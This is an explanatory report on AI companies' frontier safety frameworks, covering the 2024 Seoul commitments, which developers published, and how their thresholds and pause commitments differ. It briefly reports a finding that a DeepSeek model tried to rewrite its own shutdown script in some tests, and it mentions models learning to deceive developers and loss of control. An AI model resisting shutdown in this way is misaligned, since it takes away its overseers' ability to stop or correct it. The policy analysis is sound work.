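# Which AI developers adopted frontier safety frameworks, and what their adoption reveals

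## What is a frontier safety framework, and what did companies promise?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will look for severe dangers in its most capable models, and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" is the industry's word for models at the leading edge of ability. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such document in September 2023. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish one each. Four more later made the same promise, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published a framework. Companies give these documents different titles. Anthropic's is called a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's a Frontier Safety Framework.

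The threshold for "severe" harm is high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic (2023) used nearly the same figures in its first policy. Biased answers and misinformation mostly fall below this threshold, and companies deal with them outside these frameworks.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to METR, a framework is meant to keep the risks of building and releasing advanced models at an acceptable level. In an earlier edition, METR admitted that nobody agrees on what level is acceptable or how to work it out. Each company therefore defines the level for itself, more often in words than as a number.

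### From a threat to a halt

A frontier safety framework is a series of if-then promises, and biological weapons are the easiest case to follow. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), someone with enough training in biology could probably already build a dangerous pathogen, but lack of training stops most would-be attackers. A language model that could guide them through laboratory protocols step by step would remove that obstacle.

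OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for this worry, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a *known* biological or chemical threat. It reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous *new* threat, or if it can complete the entire process of making a biological agent without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

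OpenAI decides what counts as "meaningful" by comparing the model with the tools a novice could have used in 2021. If the baseline included today's AI systems, every company could excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. Anthropic made this point in 2023, when it left other developers' models out of its own baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

OpenAI then tests its models, both during development and before release. It tries to draw out their full ability, because a model that fails a test through poor prompting might still help a determined attacker. Someone then has to decide whether the results amount to "meaningful" help. Thresholds can be more precise than this. Anthropic's first policy defined one of its warning signs, early ability at self-replication, as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. A numerical threshold is easier to check, but its value depends on how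 well the tasks measure the ability.

If a model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI promises two kinds of protection. The first is monitoring, refusals and access limits strong enough to keep users from getting help with weapons. The second is security for the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that is effectively the model, because a thief who copies them can remove the refusals and run it. METR's 2023 page says a developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model, even to its own staff. It also says a developer that cannot prevent theft should secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until its security is good enough.

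The last part of a framework is a pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model whose risks the company cannot sufficiently reduce. OpenAI's rule for a model at the Critical threshold is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A pause commitment separates a framework from a statement of good intentions because it is the only part that could force a company to give up a product.

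In August 2026, OpenAI slowed training after finding preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It continued some Astra training in environments that met its strictest security rules. The slowdown was also a response to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face at about the same time, so the threshold clearly contributed to the delay, but it is hard to say how much.

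At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff advises on whether a threshold has been crossed and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership accepts or rejects that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who judge whether to hold a model back therefore work for the company that wants to sell it or sit on its board.

### Frameworks and system cards

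Frontier safety frameworks are easy to confuse with system cards, also called model cards. A framework sets out how a developer will act in future and covers models that do not exist yet, while a system card reports on one model, including the developer's test results, and is usually published when that model is released.

GPT-6 Astra is another example of a framework setting a threshold and a system card recording that a model reached it. OpenAI's framework had included a Critical threshold for cyberattacks since April 2025, long before any OpenAI model reached it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI promised that the system card would include details of the testing. OpenAI (2026) then reported in the system card that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

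A company can publish a safety framework without model cards, or model cards without a framework. Model cards are older, and Anthropic's 2023 policy listed them among the ordinary good practices the company already followed. But an outsider who wants to know whether a company keeps to its framework needs both, because the framework states in advance which test scores should stop a release and the model card reports the scores the model received.

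### Where the idea came from

The idea came from METR, which in 2023 was still called ARC Evals. It called the documents responsible scaling policies, "scaling" being the field's word for making models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power. METR credited much of the thinking to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In its account, a good policy had to answer five questions:

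- **Limits:** which observations about a model would show that further scaling is unsafe?
- **Protections:** which safeguards are necessary to contain the risk at present?
- **Evaluation:** how will the developer catch early warning signs in time?
- **Response:** is the developer prepared to pause if its protections fall behind?
- **Accountability:** how can others verify that the developer is doing what it promised, and how does it keep changes to the policy from being rushed or opaque?

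METR hoped to unite people who disagreed about how urgent the risks from AI were. Someone who wants a moratorium on AI and someone who thinks the worry is premature can both accept a rule that development stops if tests find a dangerous ability and otherwise continues. The rule depends on the tests, as METR said, and the science of such tests was very new.

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before the date on METR's page. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its advice and based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. AI Safety Level 1 covered models with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered the chatbots available at the time, and Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic did not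 define Level 4 but promised to do so before training a Level 3 model. It also committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to scale got ahead of its safety procedures. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) hoped that other leading developers would adopt the same standard and that this might lead to a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to solve safety problems because doing so would allow them to build the next model.

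METR recognized that if cautious developers slowed down and incautious ones did not, frameworks could leave the most capable models with the incautious ones. It therefore proposed an exception that would, in some scenarios, let a developer keep scaling if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other means of preventing it, and openly told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. I doubt that many companies would want to make that announcement, and the requirement may be meant to discourage them from using the exception.

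METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. They were a first step that a worried company could take alone, and a rehearsal for rules that would bind everyone. (California and the European Union have since written requirements of this kind into law.)

### What the Seoul commitments contain

Governments quickly took up the idea. On 21 May 2024 the United Kingdom and South Korea, joint hosts of the AI Seoul Summit, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments"). The sixteen original signatories included OpenAI, Google, Zhipu.ai in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the text, which is about two pages long and has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

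| Outcome | What signatories undertake |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, assess and manage risks (paragraphs I–V) | Assess risks across a model's life, including before release; set thresholds for intolerable risk; explain how safeguards will keep risks below them; set out what happens if a model reaches them; keep investing in all of this |
| 2. Be accountable (paragraph VI) | Adhere to the first five paragraphs, with internal governance, assigned roles and enough resources |
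| 3. Be transparent (paragraphs VII–VIII) | Report publicly on implementation, with exceptions for security and trade secrets; explain what part outsiders play, if any |

The main commitments are in paragraphs II and IV. Under paragraph II, a signatory must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It must explain how it chose them and give specific examples, and it should take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". The thresholds may be based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has breached them. Under paragraph IV, the signatory will continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at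 all". On paper, this is a strong pause commitment because it covers development as well as release.

Signatories also agreed to show how they had met these commitments by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. This is the only commitment with a deadline. It is also the easiest for outsiders to check, because they only need to see whether a company had published a framework by then.

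Two parts of the wording weaken the commitments. They apply only to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. On a literal reading, a signatory whose best model trails the leaders has no frontier models and could argue that the substantive promises do not bind it yet. Companies may also change their approaches, as long as they say publicly what they changed and why. This flexibility is sensible in a young science, but it also lets a company soften a promise without breaking the agreement.

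The text gives no institution the job of checking compliance and attaches no penalty to a breach. Each signatory assesses its own models against thresholds it chose. Home governments may receive information that is too sensitive to publish, "as appropriate", but they get no power to inspect or to stop a release. A company that missed the deadline, or trained a model past its own threshold, would face only embarrassment and its consequences.

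In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. The day after the companies' announcement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, with proposals to be discussed at the summit in France. One danger they had in mind was AI helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The French summit, however, dwelt more on the promise of AI than on its risks, which disappointed some civil society groups, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

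### What publication might tell an outsider

In the same press release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. METR had expressed a stronger hope in 2023, writing that adopting a policy should "ideally be a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice when scaling had become too dangerous and react appropriately.

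Publishing a framework is evidence that a developer is careful only if careful developers are more likely to publish than careless ones. A careful developer here means one that would stop if its own tests found a danger it could not contain. The following figures are hypothetical and assume that half of all developers are careful. If 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones publish, then 75% of publishers are careful, and publication is a good sign. If a summit deadline raises the careless rate to 90% as well, the careful share of publishers falls to 50%, and an outsider learns nothing from publication about whether a developer is careful. If 90% of careless developers publish but only 60% of careful ones do, perhaps because careless developers need the reputation more, the share falls to 40%, and publication is a mildly bad sign.

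The burden of sending a signal normally deters careless companies from sending it. An enforced pause commitment would burden a company that meant to continue regardless far more than one that would have stopped anyway. Without enforcement, adopting a framework mostly requires the staff time to write it. Voluntary environmental programs are a useful comparison because companies also joined them on their own word, and joining was sometimes a poor indicator of performance.

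A framework might make a company more careful even if it reveals nothing about how careful the company was before. Writing one forces a developer to decide which tests to run and which safeguards to build first, and METR counted this among the main benefits. So if companies with frameworks behave differently from companies without them, it could be because careful companies are more likely to publish, or because publishing changes what companies do. Which explanation is right may not matter to an outsider deciding how far to trust a developer today, but it should matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to press the remaining developers to publish, because pressure can only help if the documents change conduct.

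## Who signed, who published, and when?

Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, but they did so under different pressures, so the dates matter almost as much as the total. Three had frameworks before anyone asked them to promise one, and seven published around the February 2025 deadline.

Sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024. According to the regulatory news service MLex (2025), the UK government added four more companies on Friday 7 February 2025. They were the chip designer NVIDIA, a Californian startup called Magic that is trying to automate AI research and coding, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit, the following Monday.

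The table lists all twenty, followed by DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers that did not sign.

| Company | Country | Signed | First framework | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | May 2024 | September 2023 | 3.4 (2026) |
| OpenAI | US | May 2024 | December 2023 | 2 (April 2025) |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | US | May 2024 | May 2024 | 3.1 (April 2026) |
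| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | 2024, after Seoul | First |
| Magic | US | February 2025 | 2024, after Seoul | First |
| Meta | US | May 2024 | February 2025 | 2 (April 2026) |
| G42 | UAE | May 2024 | February 2025 | First |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | February 2025 | First |
| Microsoft | US | May 2024 | February 2025 | First |
| Amazon | US | May 2024 | February 2025 | First |
| xAI | US | May 2024 | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 |
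| NVIDIA | US | February 2025 | By March 2025 | First |
| IBM | US | May 2024 | None (governance summary) | – |
| Samsung | South Korea | May 2024 | None (on-device framework) | – |
| Inflection AI | US | May 2024 | None known | – |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None known | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | May 2024 | None known | – |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | May 2024 | None known | – |
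| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None known | – |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None known | – |
| DeepSeek | China | Did not sign | December 2026 | First |
| Alibaba | China | Did not sign | None known | – |

"First" in the last column means only that no later version is known. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, showed no revision of Meta's framework. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's safety grades for nine AI companies, dates a version 1.1 to July 2025. Other revisions may be missing too. Anthropic has revised its policy most often, and METR lists nine versions, five of them from 2026.

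### Three waves of publication

Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) released its Preparedness Framework, then labelled a beta, on 18 December that year. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. All three had therefore published frameworks before they signed the Seoul commitments, in which publication was the only item with a deadline. The commitments cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks, though the approaching summit may have influenced when Google DeepMind published its own.

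Two more companies published later in 2024. Naver, a South Korean internet company, had signed in May and published well ahead of the deadline. Magic published its "AGI Readiness Policy" before it joined the commitments in February 2025, so its signature, like those of the three early publishers, did not lead to a new document.

The other seven were Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, and all of them published in early 2025. Amazon's filename appears to contain the dates 7 and 9 February, the second being the day before the summit opened. NVIDIA's date is the least certain, but its document was public by March, when METR listed all twelve.

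That list did not grow for the rest of the year. In December 2025, METR named the same twelve companies, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, also assessed twelve. So seven frameworks appeared within about two months, and then no new company published for nine months. The deadline probably explains this pattern, since signatories without a framework had no further date to meet after the summit.

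The five frameworks from 2023 and 2024 are better evidence of a developer's own concern than the seven from 2025, because a company that cared only about its reputation would have had little reason to write one early. A company that published close to a deadline was not necessarily careless, since a large company may need months to get a document through legal review.

### xAI's draft

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is the hardest to place. It signed in May 2024, and the document that METR cited the following March was still a draft, the only one among the twelve. The file name has the date 20 February 2025, ten days after the summit opened, though xAI may have posted an earlier copy in time.

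xAI's draft was tentative even by the standards of these documents. It listed thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk, and named benchmarks xAI intended to use to measure how much Grok would help with weapons. xAI planned to publish a revised version within three months but took six, and the finished framework is dated 20 August 2025.

In that version, xAI described the thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize", which commits the company to little more than "could be used" did. But METR found two of its nine elements in the finished text that it had not found in the draft, conditions for halting deployment and arrangements for accountability. It no longer found a schedule for testing. Some of this difference may come from how METR read the text, because METR also changed its entries for Cohere and NVIDIA between the two editions without listing a new version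 of either company's document.

xAI was roughly on time if a draft satisfies the promise, but about six months late if only a finished framework does. The second reading seems fairer, because a company can disown a draft more easily, and the commitments asked signatories to show how they *had* met their undertakings. However, the Seoul commitments may not have prompted the finished framework, which xAI published in August 2025. European Union obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect that month, and the Future of Life Institute records that xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for meeting them. The August framework was still xAI's latest when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

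### How many kept the promise?

Eight signatories are not among the twelve developers in METR's December 2025 count. Six had published nothing like a frontier safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had each published something else.

METR describes IBM's document as a summary of the company's existing AI governance practices, without a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung's document covers "on-device" AI, meaning models that run on a phone or appliance instead of in a data centre. In March 2025, METR had described both more favourably, as "similar documents" published in response to the commitments.

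METR counted 12 of 20 signatories (60%) as having published a framework. Including documents from IBM and Samsung raises the total to 14 (70%). But the commitments called for a framework focused on severe risks, and neither document appears to be one, so METR's stricter count better shows how many companies kept their word.

Being that strict could also mean excluding Cohere. METR counts Cohere's framework but says it focuses on risks to the company's business customers. The harms the framework lists include malware, insecure code and unlawful discrimination. Without Cohere, the count is 11 of 20, or 55%. Classifying three documents differently changes the result by fifteen percentage points, so none of these percentages should be given much weight.

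All of them also make the commitments look better by including frameworks that companies had written before they signed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had each published one by the time they signed. The other sixteen companies promised a document they did not yet have, assuming that NVIDIA's was not already public when it signed. Eight of the sixteen had published by December 2025, or ten if IBM and Samsung count.

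When the commitments came out, Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop called them "a classic case of empty promises", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Half of the promises that had not already been kept by then were still unkept ten months after the deadline. The other half led to documents that might otherwise have come later or not at all, though it is unclear how much later. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, might well have followed their American competitors even without the summit.

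### Publication by country

Nationality separates publishers from non-publishers more sharply than anything else in the roster.

| Country | Signatories | Published by December 2025 | With IBM and Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| China | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **12** | **14** |

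Nine of the eleven American signatories had published frameworks, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. This may be because American companies take severe risks more seriously, or because the American group includes most of the richest developers and most of those with the best models. Those companies have more staff to write frameworks and receive more questions about them from journalists, legislators and their own employees. Twenty companies are too few to separate these explanations properly.

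The narrow definition of "frontier AI" may also matter, since it gives developers that trail the leaders an excuse not to write a framework, even though the promise to publish did not exempt them. Naver and G42 could have used that excuse but published anyway.

MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before the summit at which signatories were supposed to have their frameworks ready, and ten months later neither had published one. They are the strongest candidates for companies that gained recognition by joining while doing almost nothing in return, though they may have meant to publish and found it harder than expected.

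### What Chinese developers signed instead

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American foreign policy think tank, found it strongly similar to the Seoul text. In both, companies promise to look for severe dangers by red-teaming (attacking their own models to see what goes wrong), to be open about what their models can and cannot do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for safety. Carnegie hoped the resemblance would lead more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit. Only MiniMax and 01.AI signed, a few days before the summit.

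The pledge came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have signed it, so Zhipu has signed both the Chinese and the international commitments. In one clause, the academy asks companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", which is about as close as the quoted clauses come to a capability threshold. In another, it asks for closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

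A company could meet either request with internal work that no outsider sees, so the institute treats the pledge as background rather than as a framework. METR likewise gives Mistral no credit for having signed at Seoul. The institute's choice seems right, because a framework has to specify what one company will do if its own model fails a particular test, and a pledge shared by seventeen companies covers only what they all favour in general.

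China also has a state-backed document with a confusingly similar name. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September, after versions in 2024 and 2025. The framework, which companies helped to draft, classifies AI risks and recommends countermeasures to the whole industry. Its preface warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and raises the question of whether the technology could advance beyond human prediction and control. The Chinese authorities are clearly considering severe risks, but the document is industry-wide guidance and does not specify when a particular company, such as Alibaba, would hold back a model.

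One defence of the Chinese developers is that they answer to their government and have less need for voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers partly accept this, attributing the companies' framework grades largely to Chinese regulation, but they call it "complete passivity" to leave the most extreme dangers entirely to official guidance.

Chinese developers have published few safety test results that outsiders could use to check their care in the absence of frameworks. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The period begins more than two years before any company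 had a framework, and the firm noted that companies could have tested in private. It gave no matching figure for American developers.

### The roster in December 2026

Two of the six missing signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai), had still not published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral had signed two years earlier. Lack of resources is a weak excuse for Z.ai, which became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, puts its value at the time at $7 billion. The latest record that MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute had no framework is METR's list from December 2025, so their status is a little less certain.

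No publisher is known to have withdrawn its framework. Meta renamed its own the Advanced AI Scaling Framework when it issued a second version in April 2026. Some companies have added separate compliance frameworks to meet new laws. OpenAI (2026) published one in May and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. These documents do not count as first frameworks or new versions in the table.

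Magic's policy is the most likely to be dormant. In 2024 the company promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before deploying frontier coding models, and METR's December 2025 list included no later version of the policy. Magic may have lost interest in the policy, or it may just not have released a model that the promise covers.

The only new publisher is DeepSeek, which never signed. On 3 December 2026, it published a severe-risk policy on its website, the first known framework from a Chinese developer. The policy is twelve pages long, and its title calls it a summary, which suggests that a longer internal version exists. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

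An unusually large part of the policy concerns open weights. DeepSeek lets anyone download many of its models, and it cannot recall a model or keep filters on it once people have copied the file. The policy therefore requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing its weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. About a week before the policy came out, the safety organization Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. The finding probably did not prompt the policy, since a week is a short time to write one, but it shows why a separate check on open weights makes sense.

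DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers in each area of risk, by comparing it with models that already exist. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, sets out the rules for releasing weights:

- **L1:** the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may release it after ordinary safety tests.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best closed ones. It needs further analysis and stronger safeguards, and an internal ethics committee must approve the release.
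- **L3:** the model matches or beats the best closed models. The committee must approve here too, and DeepSeek must first show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and from teams such as safety, law and product, with outside experts invited when necessary.

A sensible argument for comparing a new model with existing ones is that releasing it should add little danger if anyone can already download a more capable one. But the comparison also means that another company's release can move DeepSeek's next model down a tier without making that model any safer. Anthropic left other developers' models out of its baseline in 2023 to avoid this.

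DeepSeek, which made no commitment at Seoul, has now published a framework, bringing the number of publishers to thirteen. The other twelve are signatories. At least two companies that promised a framework in May 2024 had still not published one two years later. Signing has therefore been a rather poor predictor of whether a developer would publish, especially outside the United States.

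## What do the published frameworks commit companies to?

Six of the twelve frameworks in force in late 2025 contain all nine elements METR looks for. This count can overstate how much companies have committed to, because METR records only whether a relevant passage exists. The passage may be a firm promise or a loose description of what the company might do.

METR compared the documents in December 2025 and quoted the passages it relied on. It found the nine elements in these numbers of frameworks:

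| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | Protect the model's weights from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Keep users from drawing on dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | Hold back or withdraw a model if its safeguards are not ready | 9 |
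| Halting development | Stop building a model if its safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Test in ways that bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | Test at stated points or intervals | 9 |
| Accountability | Assign responsibility and provide for oversight | 12 |
| Updating | Revise the framework over time | 12 |

METR names the companies under each element, so its table also yields a count for each company:

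| Company | Elements | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft | 9 each | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, elicitation, timing |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, elicitation, timing |
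| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, timing |

The same three elements appear in every framework, so the frameworks differ only in which of the other six they include. Cohere's includes one of those six (weight security), while Naver's and NVIDIA's include two each.

These are the frameworks as they stood in late 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since replaced theirs. xAI (2025) replaced the company's August 2025 text on 31 December and uses definitions from California's new law, although the Future of Life Institute still treated the August text as current in June 2026. xAI (2026), a further version, is dated 30 June.

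Only the six companies whose frameworks contain all nine elements include both halves of the Seoul pause commitment, which covers development and release. Amazon, for example, says it will not deploy a model whose risks it cannot contain, but METR found no matching promise to stop developing it. Pausing development matters because of the danger of theft and because, as METR points out, developers may be able to detect and correct some problems, such as a model learning to deceive them, only during training.

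Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, is the element most often missing from the frameworks. Safety training can hide an ability just as poor prompting can, so Anthropic committed to testing versions of its models without safety training. A company that sets thresholds without promising this kind of testing, as Magic and xAI did, could conclude that its model is safely below them only because the test was weak.

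### Which dangers the frameworks cover

All of the twelve frameworks except Cohere's cover chemical or biological weapons. Ten cover cyberattacks, though Anthropic had not yet set a threshold for them and promised only to keep investigating.

Companies agree less about the remaining dangers. Six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) treat automated AI research as a danger in its own right, because AI abilities could then grow faster than anyone can check them. Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI include loss of control or misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions and they may be unable to stop it. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA also include large-scale manipulation. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but its 2026 replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, added loss of control.

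Companies that name the same danger often set different thresholds for it. A model meets Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. It meets Amazon's if it can instruct a non-expert well enough to "reliably produce and deploy" one. A model that improved a novice's chances of success from poor to fair might meet Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's.

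Thresholds for automated research vary in a similar way. Anthropic's first threshold is a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's threshold for automation is a model that can replace any team at Google working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. METR gives both companies the same credit in its count.

### Biological weapons in two frameworks

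Meta and Cohere both published frameworks in February 2025, and by METR's count the two are at opposite ends of the range. The difference is clearest in how they handle biological weapons.

Meta (2025) starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, three of which concern chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. Meta describes two "threat scenarios" that could lead to this outcome: a small group learns enough science to manage complex chemical or biological work, or it becomes able to carry out difficult laboratory protocols consistently. For each scenario, Meta lists examples of the abilities a model would need, such as graduate-level biology and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts.

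Early in a model's development, Meta tests for these abilities. If the model performs well enough on them, further tests examine whether it could make the whole scenario possible. The results place it in one of three tiers:

- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Development stops.
- **High:** the model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not make it possible. Meta does not release it unless safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
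- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant help. Meta may release it.

Meta also limits its framework to dangers that are plausible, catastrophic, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. When OpenAI revised its own framework two months later, it acknowledged drawing on these criteria and added a requirement that the danger be measurable.

Cohere (2025) has no threat scenario or threshold for biological weapons. Its table of potential harms covers only discrimination, insecure code, malware and stories depicting child sexual abuse. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of each in a business setting. It judges discrimination likely. It judges malware unlikely because employers usually control how staff use their systems.

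Cohere considers a model ready for release when tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions in performance or security. This rule is definite, and it is a sensible way to catch a product that has become worse, but the dangers in Meta's framework come from models becoming more capable. A new Cohere model that had learned a great deal of virology could easily meet Cohere's standard for release.

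### Why Cohere left these dangers out

Cohere describes how other companies set thresholds for autonomy, self-replication and help with weapons, and says it focuses instead on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". When it announced the framework, Cohere (2025) contrasted these with "speculative risks", while presenting the document as part of its Seoul commitments.

One of Cohere's reasons was that, in its view, research on AI and biological weapons looked mainly at access to information, ignored the other steps an attacker would have to complete, and did not systematically compare language models with the internet. This criticism had some merit in early 2025. Meta conceded that there was not yet a definitive way to measure how much a model helps an attacker, but it chose to rely on expert judgement and, where needed, on experiments comparing people who have a model with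 people who have only existing tools. Cohere said that more work was needed and set no test of this kind for its own models.

Cohere's other reason for treating misuse as less likely is that its customers are organizations. This is a good argument, since a bank's staff using a model on the bank's own systems are a smaller worry than anonymous members of the public using a chatbot. It is weaker when customers run the models privately, because Cohere cannot see how the models are used and relies on the customers to monitor them. The argument fails if a model is stolen, a risk Cohere itself lists, because no employer would be supervising the people who use it.

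The best defence of Cohere's approach, though Cohere does not make it explicitly, is that a company that does not build at the frontier may need to commit to less. DeepSeek's rules similarly require less of a model that is weaker than those already available. NVIDIA comes closer to this position. Its framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), states that NVIDIA has no frontier models under development and applies the company's general method for assessing products.

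That method sorts models into five risk categories by intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A frontier model would fall into the highest category and need approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. Staff also rate each hazard's likelihood, severity and observability, each up to four, and multiply the three ratings for a maximum score of 64. Severity depends on how long the harm lasts and how quickly it begins. The formula doesn't include the number of people harmed, so a permanent, sudden injury to one person and a pandemic could receive the same severity score. This makes it a poor way to single out catastrophes, though it may be tolerable for comparing ordinary products.

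A company behind the frontier can write a more useful framework with little extra effort. Under Magic's framework, once the company's models passed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its promised tests had to be in place before substantial further development. G42 presumes a model safe if it scores below another developer's model on relevant public tests and an evaluation has found that other model definitely below the threshold. Otherwise G42 investigates further. Rules like these require little of a company that is well behind and more as it catches up. Being behind the frontier is a better reason for a framework to be short than for it to lack such a trigger, as Cohere's does.

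### "Will" and "may"

According to METR, both Anthropic and xAI set conditions for halting deployment. Anthropic's 2025 policy said that if the company could not put the required safeguards or an adequate substitute in place, it would withdraw the model and use a less capable one, or delete the weights if the failure was in security. xAI (2025) says only that in an emergency the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and only if it has decided that keeping the system running would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe.

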